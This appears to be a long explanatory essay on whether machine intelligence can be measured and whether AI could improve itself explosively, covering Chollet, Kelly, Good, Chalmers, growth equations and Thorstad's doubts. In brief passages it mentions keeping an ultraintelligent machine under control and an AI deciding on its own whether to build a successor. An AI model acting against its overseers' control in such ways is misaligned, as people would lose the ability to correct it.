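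François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it to any level with built-in knowledge or training data. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

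He also has a formula for how much a task demands beyond its practice examples:

Generalisation difficulty = H(S given P) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, P is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples, and H is the same kind of complexity as K. The ratio is the share of S that someone who already had P would still need to write. If P already does well enough on the test, the difficulty is zero.

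On this definition, a score is meaningless without a stated range of tasks, and Chollet thinks the human range is narrow. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when looking for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They handle two-dimensional shapes well but can hardly handle four-dimensional ones. Although Chollet had already published a well-known attack on the intelligence explosion, he sees no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit. He says that systems that learned more efficiently, or over a wider range, would have "intelligence beyond that of humans".

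The definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A language model trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime may perform well in many settings but have learned inefficiently, given how much practice it had.

### Many abilities, one ranking

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, denies that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he asks readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Nobody has a scientific way to do it. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human can match, but some of its other abilities are weak by human standards. Kelly expects machine minds to have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses, so he considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

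Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related complaint about Kurzweil and Bostrom. Both seem to assume that intelligence is one-dimensional and that intelligent agents are "well-ordered in the mathematical sense", and neither discusses intelligence at any length. (Well-ordering is actually more than they need. It would be enough that, of any two agents, one is at least as intelligent as the other.)

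One could try to rank systems by listing types of task, weighting each one and combining the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that any such recipe would be arbitrary. The same system might score 3.56 on one model of general intelligence and very differently on another that is about as plausible.

One answer is that intelligence can consist of many abilities that tend to increase together. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence to physical strength. Arms and legs have separate muscles, but healthy people tend to be stronger in both, and steroids enlarge all of them, so it makes sense to call one person stronger than another. Chollet uses a similar comparison to argue the opposite. Scores on running, swimming and throwing tests would all correlate, but human bodies are unfit for almost everywhere in the universe, including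 the surface of Venus. People's abilities correlate partly because people are built alike, and a machine has no such reason to be good at everything a clever person can do. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring from this that they have the other abilities that accompany a high IQ in people.

Good's definition needs no weights, because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity and so would rank above them however one combined the scores. Kelly doubts that any such machine can exist, because engineers can't optimise everything at once and a do-everything mind will lose to specialists. But such trade-offs limit what one can do with fixed resources. Laptop designers trade speed against weight, yet a laptop from 2026 is both faster and lighter than one from 1996. Similarly, a machine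 with far more memory and energy than a brain could be worse than a specialist machine at every task and still be better than every human.

The most useful reply for someone who expects an intelligence explosion is that they don't need to defend general intelligence. The explosion requires growth only in the abilities that matter for AI research, such as writing code, designing experiments and guessing which ideas are worth trying. A machine could be worse than a squirrel at finding acorns, or unable to comfort a child, and still design a better successor. Researchers could judge whether the successor was better at AI research without deciding how to weigh arithmetic against music.

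This seems to answer Kelly and Müller, but it also narrows the conclusion to a series of machines that get better and better at AI research. Showing that they would also excel at politics or medicine takes a further argument. Supporters can say that a good enough AI researcher would work out how to train machines for those fields too. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is less sure. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and he thinks performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

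### Bodies, surroundings and ceilings

Chollet's 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion makes a different objection. "Intelligence is situational", he wrote in a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and he thinks the environment currently limits our intelligence more than the brain does. Kelly adds that people think with their whole bodies, including the nervous system of the gut, so a mind in silicon would think differently. Riemer and Peter observe that AI fails at things any child can do. This may support the same objection, if those things are easy for a child because it has grown up with a body among other people.

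Kelly's version is easier to answer, since a machine does not have to think like a human to do AI research. Chollet's is more fundamental, because if most of our intelligence is outside our heads, a better brain might add very little.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, published a response the same year. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that large gaps in cognitive ability have gone with large gaps in the power to shape the environment, as between humans and chimpanzees. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing, so culture clearly matters enormously. But chimpanzees raised in human homes, in the same surroundings as the children, have not learned algebra. An AI system can also draw on existing libraries, laboratories and colleagues, so Chollet's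 point is a better reason to expect delays while the machine waits for the outside world than to expect no gain at all.

It would be a strange coincidence if humans were already at the maximum, as Kelly also suggests they might be. Evolution had to fit the brain through a birth canal and run it on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a data centre. His claim that there must be a maximum somewhere, since no physical quantity we know of is infinite, is more plausible, and Ord lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could lose a game that was stacked against it. Well before that point, progress might stall at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, some of them not far above human intelligence.

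### A scale without a unit

Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to choose what numbers to assign. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favour, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. If a chess program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78 per cent a year. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing about chess makes one more fundamental than the other.

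Kelly reports that he could find "zero evidence" that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, and that he asked Kurzweil for some. Kurzweil answered that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly took this as close to an admission that there was no explosion. But someone who measured the same progress in odds, or in the number of problems solved, might well have found exponential growth.

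If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, but a measure with a maximum cannot. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Its average time between failures can go to infinity on a particular day, even though all that happens that day is that its accuracy reaches 100 per cent. He calls this a coordinate singularity, after the physicists' term for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Partly to avoid these difficulties, many growth models track the efficiency of AI instead of its intelligence.

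### What scaling laws measure

For several years the best quantitative evidence that AI would keep improving came from scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this error falls as a power of the amount of computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05.

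With that exponent, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A model with an error of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5 per cent. After the increase, its error falls to 1.78 and the probability rises to 16.8 per cent. Halving the error would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. This resembles Kurzweil's description, in which steady progress requires exponentially growing effort.

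The 2020 paper favoured spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022) found instead that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the size of the model. Hoffmann's team demonstrated this with a model that outperformed one four times larger trained with the same computing power. Their formula also includes a minimum error that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

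Prediction error is a poor measure of intelligence. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time, though nobody would have called those models more intelligent than the people. The error is also averaged over every token. A model that learns long division improves only on the few tokens that contain an answer, so a large gain in ability may barely change the average.

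No single law has replaced these two. Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers, and into letting models work longer on each question. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fits S-shaped curves to success rates in such training, and the curves' ceilings differ between training methods. Success rates can't exceed 100 per cent, so some levelling off is inevitable, and the curves don't show what would happen on harder problems.

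### What the current measures show

Researchers now track AI progress mostly by testing what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's newest flagship model. The best score has risen by roughly 14 points a year since late 2024.

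One number can summarise many benchmarks only if models that do better on one tend to do better on the others. The index therefore counts against Kelly's picture of minds scattering in all directions, at least for the skills that benchmarks cover. But it can't show how fast intelligence is growing. Like Elo, it is related to the logarithm of the odds of success, so a straight line on the index could be an exponential on another scale. Choosing the benchmarks also means choosing how much weight each skill gets, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would point out.

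METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put it at three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR later found that its method had overstated recent values by up to 20 per cent, and other estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Either doubling time is the kind of evidence that Kelly said in 2017 he could not find anywhere. The tasks are mostly software work, so the measure is also closer than most to the abilities that AI research needs.

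METR's longest test tasks take a person about 16 hours, and it says it can't reliably measure time horizons beyond that. In spring 2026 it could report only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Ord thinks adding longer tasks would not solve the deeper problem, that the horizon behaves much like a time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at routine computer work, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

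Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test that missing ability to learn. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the goal, and the score depends on how efficiently they reach it compared with people, who can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best score at release was about 0.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model had a time horizon of about 12 hours. A person who could do a day and a half of professional programming but couldn't work out a simple game would be very odd. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of unevenness "strange intelligence". They conclude that neither a silly failure nor a brilliant result on one kind of test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

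The gap closed quickly, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scoring 62.7 per cent in September. It is no longer plausible that these systems can't handle unfamiliar puzzles, but that does not make them efficient learners in Chollet's sense. The foundation can keep its test games private, but it can't measure how much a model practised on similar games during training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the concern that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring only aptitude for those puzzles.

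GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day, when the foundation ran it with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Changing only the tools around the model raised its score by 37 points, which fits Chollet's 2017 claim that intelligence depends on the situation as well as the brain. It also shows that improving the situation sometimes takes little effort.

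## The argument that machines will design ever better machines

The argument from accelerating change extrapolates a historical trend without explaining its cause. Good proposed in 1965 that machines designing better machines would drive the acceleration. His argument doesn't depend on charts of historical milestones, but each of its steps needs its own defence.

### Good's argument

Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines. Since people had designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

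Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, but other writers often end the quotation just before it. Good also guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He would not guess how later ones would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design all of them.

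Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", but no single person designs a modern computer or a language model. Thousands of specialists do it together, using tools and results that others built up over decades. A machine could outdo each of them individually without matching what they achieve as a group, in which case it could not design its own successor unaided. The argument probably survives this objection, since a company that owned one such machine could run ten thousand copies of it. But Good's definition does not establish how much those copies would achieve together, or how many the company could afford to run.

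Good also assumed that a machine able to design a better one would do so, and that the improvements would not dwindle. The philosopher David Chalmers made both assumptions explicit 45 years later.

### Chalmers's three premises

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) split the argument into premises so that a critic would have to say which one is false. In his terminology, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows.

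1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He was more cautious than Kurzweil about dates. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

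Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Searle's objection that a simulated brain might not really understand anything doesn't affect either argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that only behaved as if it were superintelligent would still transform the world. The evolutionary argument is less convincing about timing. Evolution took billions of years and acted across a whole planet, and Chalmers admits that it may also have needed enormous luck.

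The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He says biological reproduction is not extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. But under the scaling laws, if developers relied on computing power alone and needed a million times more of it to halve a model's prediction error, they might be unable to afford the improvement even if the method were extendible.

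Chalmers supports the third premise by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. He labels the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator as AI₀, and AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some margin. If any machine that exceeds its creator by that margin can build a machine that exceeds it by the same margin, then AI₁ can build AI₂, AI₂ can build AI₃, and enough of these steps lead to AI++. For example, if each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and AI++ requires a hundredfold increase, 49 steps are enough.

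Chalmers adds that the chain could in principle start below the human level, with a system that was good at improving itself but poor at most other things. The argument also does not require a general measure of intelligence, since programming ability alone might be enough.

The argument for an explosion requires steps that don't shrink. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks it is the most promising place to attack the argument. In his example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that sequence designs a better one, as Good described, but all the improvements together come to only about 21 per cent. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because machines can go on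 designing better machines for ever without an explosion.

Chalmers suspects that the gains would, if anything, grow. He says small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design, and he contrasts Alan Turing, who gave the world the computer, with an average person, who designs "nothing of importance". This is weak evidence, because Turing also had years of training and decades of mathematical logic to build on, which the average person does not. More importantly, the proportionality thesis is about a sequence of designers, and comparing two people at one time can't show how such a sequence would turn out. Each designer may face a harder problem than the last because the easy improvements have already been made.

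### What "absent defeaters" excludes

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may not want to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or an AI+ may decide that creating a successor is not in its interest.

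The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give a talk on the argument and wrote about it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, though the published paper defines all three. He also took "absent defeaters" to mean the absence of anything that might get in the way. That reading would make the argument nearly empty, since hardly anyone would deny that the singularity will come unless something prevents it.

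Chalmers limits what counts as a defeater. If improvements dwindled, or if intelligence had a ceiling just above the human level, the machines would lack the capacity to keep designing better ones. That would make one of the premises false, and would not count as a defeater. The conclusion is therefore a substantial claim, that only unfavourable circumstances or a lack of will would keep superintelligence from arriving. Chalmers allows that a resource limit could count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the machines never had the capacity, and he thinks the choice doesn't matter much. It matters more if the cost of building better machines is likely to end the chain of machines, since the argument could then be sound and still be a poor guide to what will happen.

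Either way, the conclusion is conditional. Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, sums it up as "likely, but not quite inevitable" and notes that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most probable kind. He asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the American government might block the research. Their consensus was that it would not, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. They may have been right, but their judgement was about politics, and the argument about machine design does not support it.

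A believer might answer that a single AI+ determined to build a better successor would be enough, even if everyone else were reluctant. Chalmers thinks this may be correct if that system is the first AI+. If others came before it, they might be able to restrain it.

### The growth equation

Chalmers's argument gives only a rough idea of speed. To study the speed, economists and computer scientists usually write the feedback loop as an equation:

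dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent, r, is the power to which A is raised, and it measures how strongly present capability affects further growth. Doubling A doubles the speed of improvement if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

When k and the starting value of A are both 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is

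A = [1 + (1 − r) · t]^(1/(1 − r))

With r = 0.8 this becomes (1 + 0.2t)⁵, which equals 32 after five years. With r = 1 the solution is the exponential e^t, which reaches about 148 over the same period. With r = 1.2 it is 1/(1 − 0.2t)⁵, and the denominator reaches zero at five years.

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
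| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, and if r is 1.2, it takes about 13 per cent less time. The version of the AI 2027 forecast in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last corresponds to an r of about 1.15.

The date of the infinity is extremely sensitive to r. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and showed that infinity arrives at time n. An exponent of 2 gives one year, 1.2 gives five years and 1.01 gives a hundred. Two researchers who estimated r at 1.2 and 1.01 would predict singularities 95 years apart, and a third who estimated it at 0.99 would predict none.

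In recent models r comes from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord sets out the derivation, which starts from Jones's equation

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. It is at most 1, and when it is below 1, twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. If the number of researchers stays fixed, β keeps growth below exponential.

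AI changes this because better AI amounts to more researchers. Let A be efficiency, the amount of research work that AI can do with a unit of computing power. A company with a fixed amount of computing power C then has a workforce of C × A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

This equation has the same form as the first, with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth tends to infinity if λ is greater than β.

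Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which raises its output by 62 per cent, since some of the extra effort is duplicated. Each further percentage improvement also becomes 41 per cent harder. The larger workforce more than makes up for this, so efficiency grows 15 per cent faster than before, and r is 1.2. If β were 0.9 instead, r would be 0.8 and growth in efficiency would gradually slow. The equation does not determine the real values of λ and β, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the growth assumptions behind an explosion are scientifically implausible.

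The derivation also assumes that AI does all the research, so it doesn't describe a period in which people and machines work together. Because A stands for efficiency, the explosion is in the quantity of AI work, which is why Ord calls it a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

Moravec had already derived a singularity with a shorter argument in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that computer speed, V, rises exponentially with the world's knowledge, W, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t, which is Moore's Law. If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. Then dV/dt = V², so r is 2.

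In Jones's terms, Moravec had set λ to 1 and β to 0, which means that no effort is wasted and ideas do not get harder to find. In a mailing-list post from the same year, Hanson (1999) quotes the programmer Hal Finney's objection that returns would diminish and that coordinating more and more computers would cause "friction". Economists now include both effects in their models.

### Rounds of improvement take time

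The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though an AI system became slightly more capable at every instant and immediately put the gain to work. Real developers work in rounds. They design a system, build it and train it, and only then can it help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Treating the rounds as separate steps, he proves that capability reaches infinity by a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

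- the generation times of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total
- the gains from all the rounds, added together, grow without limit

Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can become infinite in a finite period only if infinitely many rounds fit into that period. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero, fast enough that the total time stays finite. If it does, the size of the gains hardly matters, and adding 1 in every round is enough.

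Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, so whether a process has a singularity seems to be a poor guide to how dramatic it would be to live through. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time falls slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, while each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the first round takes a year and A starts at 1, A has 620 digits after about two years. It never becomes infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. In another example, the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the gains themselves dwindle, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A reaches only about 70 after fifty years, but becomes infinite after about a hundred.

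The best-known case of shrinking rounds comes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once AI does the research, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast and halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky used the same series in 1996, when he expected a singularity by 2021, though he later stopped endorsing the estimate.

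Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a training run has to finish or a factory has to retool. The first four rounds take as long as before and end three months before year four. The fifth takes those three months, so by year four speed has doubled five times and is 32 times its starting value instead of infinite. From then on it grows 16-fold a year, which is very fast but still exponential.

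The two versions are closer than they seem from the figures "infinite" and "32". One day before its end date, the version without a floor has gone through ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth. The version with a floor reaches the same level fifteen months later. Until its last day, the first version does nothing that the second could not match fairly soon.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses a more careful model than this series. The cost of computing halves every four years at first, then faster as machines join the human computer scientists. If the yearly budget would buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole computer science community, the equations reach infinity in four to five years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth they take more than 21.

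He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion, but only $100 million forty years later. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, the model would reach infinity after about 11 more years, around 2036, provided somebody had written the software. "Though infinity is a bit high", he added, growth of at least a hundredfold seemed very likely. He was least confident in the model's assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Costs had continued to fall only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, and he said that faith in further ones rested on past performance.

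In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that his model might be too pessimistic in one respect. He thought a machine with n times the capacity of one scientist would do much more than n times the work, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than people can by talking. In Jones's equation this would put λ above 1, which economists normally rule out for human researchers.

Some improvement loops are more likely than others to have a minimum length. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the most advanced way of printing circuits on chips takes decades, while designing better training for a new model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the whole system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. He thinks each kind of loop could become much shorter, but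 finds it very unlikely that the length of any could approach zero.

### Faster than exponential, never infinite

Growth can be faster than exponential even if every round takes some minimum time. Suppose that each round takes a year and squares capability, A. Starting from 2, A goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes 4 billion in the fifth year. The doubling time halves every year, yet A is finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds has gone by. The standard growth equation cannot represent this kind of growth, since any r above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time. Ord shows that when rounds have a minimum length, this is the only kind of faster-than-exponential growth possible.

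It can also come from a continuous equation if the right-hand side isn't a simple power. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A · log A

whose solution, A₀^(e^t), is an exponential of an exponential. He thinks it could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total, because they learned a little from one another.

This growth has no singularity, but it is fast. If A starts at 2, it passes 1.1 million after three years, while the standard equation with r = 1.2 and the same starting point reaches only about 690. In the standard equation, A becomes infinite after four years and four months, but it remains smaller than in the first equation until the last hour before that point.

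Kurzweil preferred the equation with the logarithm because it never becomes infinite. Ord quotes a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec in which Kurzweil found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* contains formulas that do become infinite, but Kurzweil dismisses them for a similar reason.

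Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations stop being valid as the date approaches, and Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule them out. Modellers who use an equation with r above 1 claim that it fits part of the climb better than an exponential would. It could do so over a huge range of capability, even if the climb lasted only a few months. The objection that nothing physical can be infinite is correct but does not count against this claim.

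The mathematics can show what would follow from given values of λ, β and generation time, but finding the actual values takes evidence. Ord doubts that measurements could ever confirm that a process was heading for infinity, because that depends on how growth behaves at levels of capability nobody has reached. Rising growth rates are not enough to confirm it, since capability would never become infinite if monthly growth went from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, and kept rising in steps of 10 percentage points. An estimate of r above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but r could fall later, and the available measures of AI are too noisy to distinguish 0.99 from 1.01. Generation time should be easier to measure, since a company knows when it started and finished each model, and Ord suggests that governments might require the leading developers to report it.

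Ord thinks a plausible course would begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. The growth rate would then climb as AI took over the work and shortened each round of improvement. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and it would eventually level off near a ceiling. He thinks even a far milder process could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

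## Whether AI research would speed up or run into limits

In the growth equation, AI research speeds itself up only if λ, which measures how much extra researchers add, is larger than β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Neither value follows from the equation, so people have looked for evidence in the history of other technologies and, in 2026, in AI companies' internal data.

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most systematic case for doubt. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, which is too slow for most accounts of an explosion. By contrast, in one of Bostrom's models intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold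 by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins by arguing that an initially implausible claim needs strong evidence, and that it isn't enough to show that explosive growth is physically possible or that nothing rules it out. This seems right about the claim he is attacking, in which growth continues until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, but it has less force against more modest claims. It would be unusual for a company to make five years of progress in one year and then slow down, but believing this would not require extraordinary evidence.

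His main empirical argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. For computer chips, he relies on the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who found in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.5 per cent a year. Moore's Law survived because the industry kept putting more people and money into research.

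AI systems might avoid one cause of slowing research, which is that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. Thorstad agrees that machines are very good at mastering existing knowledge. But easy discoveries would still be scarce, whoever does the research. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement would compound into a large one over many rounds.

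He then argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If engineers made the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times faster. Better AI hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He is right that one bottleneck is enough, but it also matters how tight the limit is. A bottleneck that held research to ten times its present speed would rule out Bostrom's model but still allow a decade of progress in a year.

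Physical limits are a special case of this. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect slower progress in chips. They are weaker reasons to doubt the "labour explosion" Ord describes, in which a company keeps the same chips and improves only the software that runs on them. Software has limits too. Thorstad suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, since computer scientists have worked on them for decades, but nobody has shown how close they are.

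Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. A 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Thorstad adds that if intelligence had grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

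This is the weakest of the five, because whether growth looks linear depends on the unit, as with chess ratings. Thorstad anticipates this kind of reply and invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which has been doubling every few months, is now a candidate. But computing power has also been growing exponentially, so the time horizon doesn't refute his point about returns.

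### What Chalmers and Bostrom leave unproved

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, if true, would overcome these obstacles. Thorstad replies that the example of Turing is a poor guide to later rounds of improvement because it comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy gains were all still available.

Chalmers also moves from intelligence to design ability. Thorstad says that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design computers. If Chalmers restated the whole argument in terms of design ability alone, the machine Turing designed would itself need to be good at designing machines, and it's not obvious that it could design them at all. So the Turing example fails, though the thesis it was meant to support could still be true.

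Bostrom models the speed of progress as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to make a system slightly more intelligent. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires optimization power to stay high while recalcitrance stays low.

Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's reasons plausible but too weak. For example, engineers who had just built the first working emulation of a human brain could probably simplify it and speed it up. A system trained on a small database would improve if its developers gave it the whole Library of Congress. Each would bring a burst of easy gains, but Bostrom concedes that returns on improving emulations might soon diminish. Thorstad thinks other reasons, such as the possibility that only one software insight is missing, restate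 the hypothesis.

One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting progress to speed up rests on a factual mistake. Harris explains in *Summary* that Bostrom claimed a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. The effort had in fact been rising steeply throughout that time. If it had been constant, a machine that added to it would shorten the next doubling, and the one after that would be shorter still.

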